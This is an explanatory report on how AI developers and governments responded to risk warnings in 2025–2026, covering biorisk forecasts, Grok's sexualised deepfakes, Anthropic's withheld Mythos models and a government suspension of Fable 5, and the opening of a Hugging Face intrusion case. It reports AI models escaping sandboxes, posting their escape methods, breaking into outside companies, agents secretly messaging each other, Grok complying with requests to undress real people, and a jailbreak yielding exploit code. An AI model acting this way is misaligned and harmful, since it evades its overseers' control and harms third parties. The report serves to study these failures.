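The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025. It asked them to estimate the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, and rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI models had gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

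Most of the experts did not expect models to match such a team until after 2030. Testing with SecureBio, a non-profit that helped create the test, suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done so in April 2025. Anthropic's results are consistent with this, since even Sonnet 3.7 had scored above the 22.1% average for individual expert virologists.

A developer that scheduled its safeguards by the dates experts forecast would have been about five years late. Anthropic was ready because it had watched the trend in its own models and started early, so it did not need to predict accurately when the danger would arise.

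The experts also thought safeguards would work well. If suppliers had to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and AI companies kept their models proprietary and protected them against jailbreaks, the median estimate of the yearly chance of at least 100,000 deaths fell from 1.5% to about 0.4%. Taken literally, that reduction of 1.1 percentage points would avoid 1,100 expected deaths per year. No single company could achieve it alone, because DNA screening depends on governments and suppliers, and a determined user can switch to a less protected model.

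These probabilities are very uncertain. In a later survey by the same institute on a similar question, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. Estimates this uncertain can justify an easy precaution, but they would be a poor basis for a long delay.

### The trial in a real laboratory

Writing a plan for a biological weapon is much easier than making one, so a model's ability to help with the plan may not show how much it would help someone make the weapon. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) raised this kind of doubt three weeks after the release of Opus 4. The largest public experiment on the question, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), began that June. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory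 experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet only.

Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Their laboratory was equipped and had an inventory of materials, but they had no instructions. The models ran without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous answers, so the experiment measured roughly what Anthropic needed to know, which was how much an unprotected model helps.

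Four of the 77 participants with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. More participants with models succeeded at cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%), though this too could be chance. They also got further overall, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

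The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, participants with models came to find them less helpful, while those without grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

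The result surprised most forecasters. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict it. The median forecasts were 12% success without models and 27% with them, a ratio of 2.25, which is not far from the 2.53 in Anthropic's planning trial. The virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, were the most accurate, predicting 8% and 16%. If Anthropic expected in 2025 that better plans would mean more success in the laboratory, many of these forecasters had similar expectations.

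### Did Opus 4 need the protections?

The laboratory trial weakens the case that Opus 4 reached the threshold. With a model's help, people wrote much better plans, but novices were no more likely to complete the practical work. Even the upper end of Hong and colleagues' range, 2.62, is below Anthropic's cutoff of 2.8, although the two figures measure different things. If Anthropic had had this evidence in May 2025, it could have argued much more confidently that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

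However, nine completions among 153 people are weak evidence. Suppose someone initially gave a 50% chance to models making no difference to novices and a 50% chance to models doubling their success rate. The completions fit "no difference" about 2.6 times as well as "doubled" when each is given its best-fitting success rate, so the chance of a doubling falls only to about 28%.

The experiment was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants received equipment and materials that a terrorist would have to obtain without attracting attention. But they worked alone for about 156 hours in total, or four weeks of full-time work, and could not ask anyone for advice. Anthropic's threshold covers groups as well as individuals, and a group with a year could try again many times, so the small advantage at the intermediate steps might matter more to it.

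After learning the result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. These estimates also include accidents and attacks that don't involve AI, so the risk added by AI may have fallen by more than a third. But under the cost-loss rule, a fall of a third reverses a decision to take a precaution only if the original probability was less than one and a half times the threshold for acting. For a precaution as cheap as a classifier, the original probability was probably well above that level.

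Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to predict the results of a repeat of the trial. The median forecast was that 7% of people with models would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If a future trial found 25% success with models and 5% without, the forecasters would raise their estimate of the probability of a large outbreak to 0.7%. The forecasters had overestimated the models of 2025, but experts had earlier expected progress on the virology test to take years longer than it did, so past errors don't reliably show whether new forecasts are too high or too low.

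Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, almost nine months after Anthropic launched Opus 4 and two weeks after it launched Opus 4.6. Waiting for evidence of this quality would have cost Anthropic far more than running the classifiers, and the results would have applied to a model it had already replaced.

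## Grok's image tools, 2025–2026: warnings from outside the company

xAI, the AI company Elon Musk started in 2023, makes the chatbot Grok. People use Grok through its own app and website and on X, formerly Twitter, which xAI also owned. When xAI released an image and video generator in August 2025, a journalist got it to produce fake nude videos of a celebrity on her first try. This harm had already occurred, unlike the danger that Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4 against. Within days of the release, consumer groups forecast what would happen if xAI removed one particular safeguard. Around New Year 2026, X users had Grok put real women, and some children, into bikinis and sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly.

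### The forecast of August 2025

xAI released the generator, Grok Imagine, on 4 August 2025. Users could turn an image into a short video in one of four styles, including "Spicy", which an xAI employee had advertised as able to "do nudity". Jess Weatherbed of The Verge tried it the next day and got topless videos of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity. On 7 August xAI made the tool free for everyone.

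A week later, 15 consumer, privacy and child-safety groups wrote to law enforcement agencies, in Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025). They had found that xAI didn't offer the Spicy option for uploaded real photographs, but that users could avoid this limit by first generating a lookalike. They warned that xAI could remove the limit at any time, and that users would then produce a flood of deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos) of people who had plainly not consented. They added that Musk and his platform had a habit of removing safeguards in the name of free speech.

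This was an unusually good warning. More than four months ahead, the groups identified the safeguard and predicted what would follow if xAI removed it. They gave no probability or date, and they expected trouble from Spicy videos, while the later flood was mainly edited still pictures that Grok posted on X. But they were right that the danger came from letting people use real photographs.

The groups sent the letter to the attorneys general of every state, the 93 United States Attorneys' offices and the Federal Trade Commission, but not to xAI, according to Consumer Federation of America's *CFA renews urgent call for enforcement against xAI*. That was a reasonable choice for groups who believed xAI was breaking the law, but the warning could change the product only if an official acted on it or someone at xAI chose to take notice. The groups wrote to the authorities again on 5 January 2026,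 after the flood of images had begun.

### What people inside had seen

Some employees already knew about the problem. A person who worked on the image generator told the Washington Post that users had often asked Grok to "undress" people since spring 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, Washington Post investigation, February 2026). Users also complained publicly, and one post on X in June got more than 27 million views.

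Two people told the Post that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The teams also struggled to find out which group at xAI to contact. X usually detected child sexual abuse material by matching pictures against a database of known illegal images, which wouldn't include a picture Grok had just edited.

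xAI's own AI safety team, which worked on major harms such as cyberweapons, had two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI had dozens of people on similar work. Three of the senior employees responsible for safety and model behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving.

*Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, a CNN report, quotes a source who said Musk "was really unhappy" about limits on Grok Imagine at a staff meeting a few weeks before the flood. Another source said employees had consistently raised concerns about inappropriate content, including with Musk. He also promoted a new measure of success at xAI, "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to Grok. Most of these accounts come from anonymous current or former insiders, though the Post also obtained documents. xAI sent CNN an automated reply that read "Legacy Media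 Lies", and neither Musk nor xAI answered the Post's questions.

### Counting the images

In December 2025 xAI added image editing to X, letting any user tag Grok under someone's photograph and ask for changes. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dates the feature to 29 December. Two days later Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in a New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

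Three groups estimated how many of the pictures were sexual. Conger and her colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to identify which were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, used AI to help classify a random sample and scaled up the result. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, looked at a slightly earlier period.

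| Analysis | Images examined | Finding | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000, from 1–7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women | 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | 20,000, from 29 December–8 January | 65% were sexualised; 101 images showed children | 3 million in 11 days, including 23,000 of children |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000, from 25 December–1 January | 53% of images of people showed minimal clothing | – |

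The two totals differ partly because CCDH also counted men and children and covered two more days. CCDH's broad definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Its figure for children is the least certain because CCDH scaled it up from 101 pictures. Sampling error alone would give a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and misjudging whether someone is 17 or 19 could add a larger error.

None of the three could tell who had consented. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, found that the trend may have started with adult performers who asked Grok for pictures of themselves as advertising. Some of the pictures may show people who don't exist. So there is no good count of victims or illegal images. But even if nine in ten images in the lower estimate were harmless, 180,000 would remain. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000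 videos at its peak in 2023.

Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and that it would refuse to make anything illegal. If hostile users tricked it, he said, the company would fix the bug immediately. His statement about naked images could be true despite CCDH's count, which included children who were sexualised but not naked. The rest of his defence is harder to reconcile with AI Forensics' finding that Grok followed users' requests to put minors in erotic positions. Musk also put the responsibility on users, warning that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it.

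### Which pressure worked

On 1 January a user complained that the feature didn't properly protect children, and an xAI employee replied that the team was looking into tighter guardrails. The Times estimated that Grok posted about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day over the next week. X limited Grok's image generation to paying users on 8 January.

Publicity alone did not hurt the company's business. X's head of product said on 6 January that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, though he did not mention the images. Daily downloads of the Grok app from 1 to 19 January were 72% above the same period in December, and Musk boasted about its place in the app-store rankings. Some people may have downloaded the app for reasons unrelated to the images, but executives watching these numbers would have seen no commercial reason to stop them.

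The publicity led regulators and governments to act. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to respond (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). X imposed the payment limit one day before that deadline. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). Two days later, about two weeks after Musk's bikini post, X announced that its Grok account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok, and India ordered X to review it. Because so many governments acted at once, nobody outside the company can tell which of them caused X to make these changes.

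The payment limit greatly reduced the number of images, but it also meant X was charging for the feature. Conger and colleagues found that after the second restriction, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. On 22 January, they also found that people could still make sexual images privately in Grok's app and on its website.

Apple had more direct control over the app. It told US senators that in January it had found both X and Grok in violation of its rules. MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026) reports that X had largely fixed its violations by its next submission, but that Apple rejected Grok's and threatened to remove the app. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple approved Grok only on a second submission, after xAI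 made further changes. This is the clearest case of one outsider getting a change, because Apple could refuse the update until xAI complied. Apple made the threat privately, so it could not deter other developers. None of these accounts mentions pressure from payment companies, although X was by then selling access to the tool.

Ofcom also takes credit for restrictions on Grok's standalone app, saying that xAI blocked images of real people in revealing clothing after the two talked. Ofcom had no power to investigate how the app created images, because of a gap in the Online Safety Act. The Post found that users in the United States could still make such images. xAI had promised to block them only where they were illegal, so Ofcom could do little for people in the United States.

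### A recipient, a test, or the will to act

xAI had a published safety framework throughout this period. xAI (2025) dated one version 20 August, six days after the consumer groups' letter. It covered malicious use, chiefly weapons and cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI. To be released, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and lie in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty. There was no threshold for sexual images. xAI did promise to train its models to refuse clearly criminal requests that risked severe harm to others, which arguably covers sexualised pictures of children, but set no test for it. Its acceptable use policy separately banned users from sexualising children and from depicting people pornographically. xAI had therefore recognised the harm, but wrote the rule for its customers and not for its own launch decisions.

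Other developers' frameworks have a similar gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study from December 2025, found that these frameworks tend to focus on preset categories and lack processes for detecting new threats. But the largest companies usually placed strict limits on sexual images of real people through ordinary product rules, so a company can restrict such images even if its framework omits them.

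In the next version, dated 30 December, xAI made "risk owners" responsible for monitoring signs of danger, including public comments on X. It had already described public use of Grok on X as a way to find risks and respond rapidly. This method finds a problem after people have encountered it. An employee responsible for receiving outside warnings and answering them before a launch might have connected the August letter to the December feature, and X's safety teams would have known whom to contact.

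Testing for this harm would have taken little effort. If Grok complied with 90% of requests to undress someone, three separate requests would have had a 99.9% chance of at least one success. X may also have had a legal duty to assess the risk. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, but Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X's three annual reports never assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or closely enough related that the reports should have included it. Ofcom is also examining whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026).

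However, with a better channel for outside warnings or a formal test, xAI would mostly have learned what some of its employees already knew. The company probably lacked the will to act. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that a developer can scan images for children and make a model more cautious, although this slows answers, takes more computing and leads the model to refuse some requests wrongly. X found a way to block most bikini requests within two weeks once regulators were involved. Musk had the power to stop the launch, and if the insiders are right that staff warned him directly, he heard the objection and wanted looser limits anyway.

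The cost-loss rule suggests why. Safeguards would have required some computing and, more importantly, reduced the usage that Musk was trying to increase. If a company expects to gain more from a harmful feature than it will pay in fines and lawsuits, it has no financial reason to act, even if it is certain the harm will occur. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, makes a version of this claim in a lawsuit that calls the weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature", though he has yet to prove it. Musk may also have believed that Grok would refuse illegal requests and that anything legal was the user's business.

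### Where things stood in late 2026

Reuters found in February that, despite the restrictions, Grok still made sexualised images even when users told it that the subjects had not consented. The site was still hosting deepfakes of famous women in June, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). By October, after more talks with Ofcom, the company had blocked pornographic images on standalone Grok for people in Britain.

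xAI tried to hire more safety staff after the scandal, but it also lost Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, in February, as reported in Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). The framework that xAI (2026) adopted on 30 June covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It still has no category for sexual images, though it allows for other risks. It also lists feedback from users and other third parties among the ways to identify serious incidents, so an outside warning now has a formal route into the company.

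Penalties have come much more slowly than the product changes. In October Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding on whether X had broken the law. The European Commission's investigation, which began in January, was still open in early December, when an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November. SpaceX bought the company in February and has since renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*, the company maintains that it acted promptly when it learned of the misuse. The courts may now have to decide when that was, and the letter of August 2025 could have more effect as evidence on that question than it had as a warning.

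## Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6, 2026: limited release and government requests

In April 2026, three months after X restricted Grok's image editing, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because it was too good at hacking. The warning came from Anthropic's own tests and reached the people in charge before any launch. By June, the US government was acting on similar warnings. It barred foreigners from using two later Anthropic models, which made them unavailable to everyone for nearly three weeks, and it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

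### What Anthropic found

Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, so Anthropic held its first 24-hour alignment review before letting employees use the model widely, according to the model's system card. Internal use began on 24 February. Tests then showed that, without human help, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers.

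Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, reported thousands of serious flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video-software code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic reported these flaws to the software's maintainers, who fixed them before it described them. For many others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets it prove later what it knew. By comparison, Anthropic's best public model at the time, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 zero-days in open-source software, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026).

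This warning was much better than most in the earlier cases because it was specific and outsiders could check part of it. It did not include an estimate of how many attacks a public release would cause. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime costs perhaps $500 billion a year worldwide. If general access had raised that by 1% for the nine weeks before Anthropic had a version with strong safeguards, the extra damage would have been about $860 million. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows how a small effect on a very large problem could justify a short delay. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison (2026) thought the restriction sounded necessary.

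No rule required Anthropic to limit the release. Anthropic says in a footnote to the system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which focuses on biological and chemical weapons, misaligned models and automated research. It judged the catastrophic risks in those areas to be low. xAI's framework had likewise not covered the harm that Grok caused, so in both cases the decision depended on what the executives wanted.

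Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous abilities, told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. An ordinary release would also have been hard to explain because a draft announcement had already leaked. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the draft's prediction that coming models would exploit flaws in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders".

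### A head start for defenders

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity. It offered up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output.

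The limited release was meant to give defenders time. Attackers can exploit a flaw until maintainers write a patch and users install it. If defenders search first with the best tool available, they can close many flaws before attackers have one as good. Graham expected other companies to release comparable models in six to 18 months.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by early June. That is roughly 200 for each of the first 50 or so partners in eight weeks. Checking the flaws, reporting them and getting them repaired now took longer than finding them. Anthropic added about 150 more organisations to the project, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare.

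The head start appears to have been shorter than Graham forecast. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to its first outside customers on 26 June, 80 days after the Glasswing announcement, and released it to the public in July. A source told Axios that the government considered the model's abilities "Mythos-like". That description comes from one anonymous source, not a side-by-side test of the two models. If it is right, even the early end of Graham's range was about three months too late. The newsletter that carried his estimate also reported that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model.

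Anthropic also ended its restriction while much of the world's software still needed fixing, because it trusted its new filters. On 28 May it said it had made "swift progress" on safeguards and expected to release Mythos-level models to all customers within weeks, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed safeguards robust enough for such a release. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with what it called its strongest safeguards ever. Perhaps it finished the work that week, or the 2 June post was already out of date.

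### Was it too expensive to sell?

A rival explanation for the limited release is that Mythos Preview cost too much to run for the public, and that Anthropic presented a shortage of computing power as caution. The price was high. The free credits don't rule this out, because Anthropic could have afforded $100 million for some 50 organisations, about $2 million each, and still been unable to serve millions of people. Its successor was expensive too. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found Fable 5 notably slower and more expensive than Opus 4.8. In July most subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after a week they had to pay extra for it.

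But a company with an expensive model can raise the price or run a waiting list. It doesn't need to limit customers to using the model for cybersecurity.

The releases of 9 June are a better test of whether cost explains limited access. That day Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everyone but gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of Glasswing partners it trusted. The two are the same underlying model and should cost about the same to run, so cost cannot explain the difference in access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that a later version, Mythos 5.1, also went only to a small set of vetted organisations. From 6 October, security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's advanced cyber abilities.

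The cost of running the model may still have mattered in April, when Anthropic had no version with safeguards to sell and possibly less computing capacity. A model that is expensive to run earns less profit per sale, so the company loses less by withholding it. That would have made the cautious choice easier, but it doesn't mean the stated reason was false.

### The precedent of GPT-2

OpenAI had held back a model seven years earlier. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could write several paragraphs of plausible English. It released only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others and send spam. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and of making its claims impossible to check. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence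 of misuse so far". By then two computer science graduates had built and published a similar model.

Zvi concludes in *Claude Mythos* that GPT-2 was harmless but that the concern was highly reasonable at the time, because OpenAI did not know what it had or how text on demand would affect the world. That seems fair, since the warning was a false alarm but the precaution only delayed a research model by nine months. The full model has been public ever since without any well-known disaster. The lack of misuse by November was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had released only the smaller versions until then.

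The GPT-2 case is a poor guide to Mythos because OpenAI was guessing what people might do with machine-written text, while Anthropic had a long list of flaws in software that people were using. In both cases, other developers soon caught up with the company that had held back its model.

### Washington withdraws Fable 5

Anthropic had been briefing the Commerce Department and the US cybersecurity agency about Mythos since the spring. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to offer their most powerful models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, according to The News International's *OpenAI delays public launch of GPT-5.6 amid US government vetting*. Officials had argued for weeks over how restrictive and mandatory to make it.

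Fable 5 came out a week later. Before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped Anthropic test its safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. The administration still tried to stop the release and failed, according to an Axios report that 9to5Mac quoted.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose.

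The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it pointed out flaws in software, and in one case it also wrote code showing that a flaw could be exploited. The government learned of their report within three days of the launch.

Anthropic had to act on the warning while knowing less about it than the officials who issued the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic had to work out for itself which report had prompted the directive. After reviewing that report, it said the flaws it described were minor and already known.

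After two weeks of testing, Anthropic had a stronger argument. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It adds that every model Anthropic tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. But this account comes from a company that had just lost its best product, and an administration official gave Axios a different one, in which another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos.

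A narrow jailbreak is weak evidence of poor safeguards if nearly every model has one, as Anthropic says. Suppose officials thought there was a 20% chance that Fable 5's safeguards were weak, and that skilled testers can find a narrow jailbreak in every weakly protected model and in 95% of well-protected ones. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.05, so Amazon's report should have raised their estimate to 21%. An official could reply that a bypass within days is much more worrying if well-protected models usually take weeks to bypass.

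Export controls were a poor fit for the concern because they restrict foreigners, and an American criminal could have used the same bypass. American users lost access to the models only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users.

### What changed before the models returned

On 26 June, the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. In a letter quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce.

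Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That opinion is hard to reconcile with the suspension, unless the officials who ordered it had not consulted those researchers or had other worries.

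Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. If Anthropic's account of the bypass is right, the new classifier reduced the danger very little, and the government gained mainly from these commitments.

Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would have scored very low on the first measure. An agreed scale would have given the two sides a specific basis for their argument on 12 June.

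Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. But it said that recalling a product over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases if that standard were applied across the industry.

### GPT-5.6 and the request to wait

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called it the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI had already let officials preview the model's abilities. The report's source described no particular flaw or incident. The government was worried about any model as capable as Mythos, and Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested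 and approved GPT-5.6.

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it began a limited preview for partners whose details it had shared with the authorities. Sam Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. OpenAI warned publicly that making such a process permanent would keep useful tools from businesses and security professionals. It released the model to the public in July. The administration was still building its framework for testing such models, so GPT-5.6 had no settled standard to meet. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the restriction ended because of what officials found or because OpenAI had waited long enough.

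OpenAI may have agreed without finding the warning convincing, because it had just watched a competitor lose its best model overnight. Suppose a short delay would cost a company $50 million and a forced withdrawal after launch would cost $300 million. Even if the company thinks its model is perfectly safe, it should accept the delay if refusing would raise the chance of a forced withdrawal by more than about 17 percentage points. But OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Fable suspension, so it may well have cooperated without the threat.

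The government's request to OpenAI, two weeks after its directive to Anthropic, makes it less likely that the directive was punishment for Anthropic's months-long feud with the Pentagon. The two cases were not identical, however, because OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after its own.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting American models would undercut the country in its race with China. According to Axios, two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems already matched the best American ones on cybersecurity. If attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere, restricting one company's model prevents only a small part of the harm, which weakens the case for delay under the cost-loss rule. Others welcomed the government's involvement but wanted predictable rules. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up,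 pointed out that if the rules relied on benchmarks, developers might learn to game them.

### Model 2

On 14 August Anthropic published a risk report that mentioned a stronger model, Model 2, which the company had no plans to release. Employees were using Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for programming, longer autonomous tasks and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory models it never intends to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*), so its decision not to release Model 2 was not necessarily a response to any warning.

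*Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) suggests that Model 2 might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors catch up. The scores it reports favour specialisation. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general ability index, which Zvi estimates is about a month's progress, but it scored 62.8% against Mythos 5's 50.3% on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers.

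Withholding a model keeps criminals from buying access to it, but the model can still do damage inside the company, where it writes code and produces data that may help train its successors. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before the public learned what it could do. In one test, the model broke out of an environment with restricted internet access and posted how it had done so on obscure public websites. Anthropic also disclosed in the system card that it had discovered mistakes late in its evaluations that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities.

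In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It had also become less confident about what Model 2 could do, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements. Zvi noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, could have asked for an outside review of the report but had not.

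People who work for a developer can misuse a model too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* found in the same report that the classifiers Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4, the model's main safeguard, did not cover its contractors' conversations until April 2026, eleven months later. This was a large gap, although contractors are easier to trace than anonymous customers and nothing suggests that any of them sought a weapon.

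Anthropic's own tests provided the most direct evidence that keeping a model inside a company doesn't contain every risk. During those tests, its models broke into three outside companies without Anthropic's knowledge. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. On 10 August, members of Congress demanded details in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). A follow-up letter from the same office listed questions that Anthropic had still not fully answered, including whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it that such an incident could happen.

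## The Hugging Face incident, 2026: early signals during testing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents were responsible. Members of Congress later wrote to Anthropic and asked whether anyone had warned it that such an incident could happen. Several people at OpenAI had given such warnings. Before the attack, one of OpenAI's teams had seen models reach the internet without permission, a monitoring tool had raised an alert, and two employees had told executives that the company was not monitoring its tests properly.

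Grok's image tools and the flattering version of GPT-4o caused harm after release, but testing itself caused the harm at Hugging Face, mostly through a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in Fortune (2026) that safety checks tied to release dates don't account for how heavily companies already use their newest models internally.

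### Signals in May, June and July

OpenAI published the most detailed timeline on 26 August, in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. In May, agents in training runs began leaving each other messages through shared internal software, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. By 26 May some had also reached the internet. An internal team noticed both problems at about that time, more than six weeks before the attack. OpenAI has not identified the team or explained what it did with the observation.

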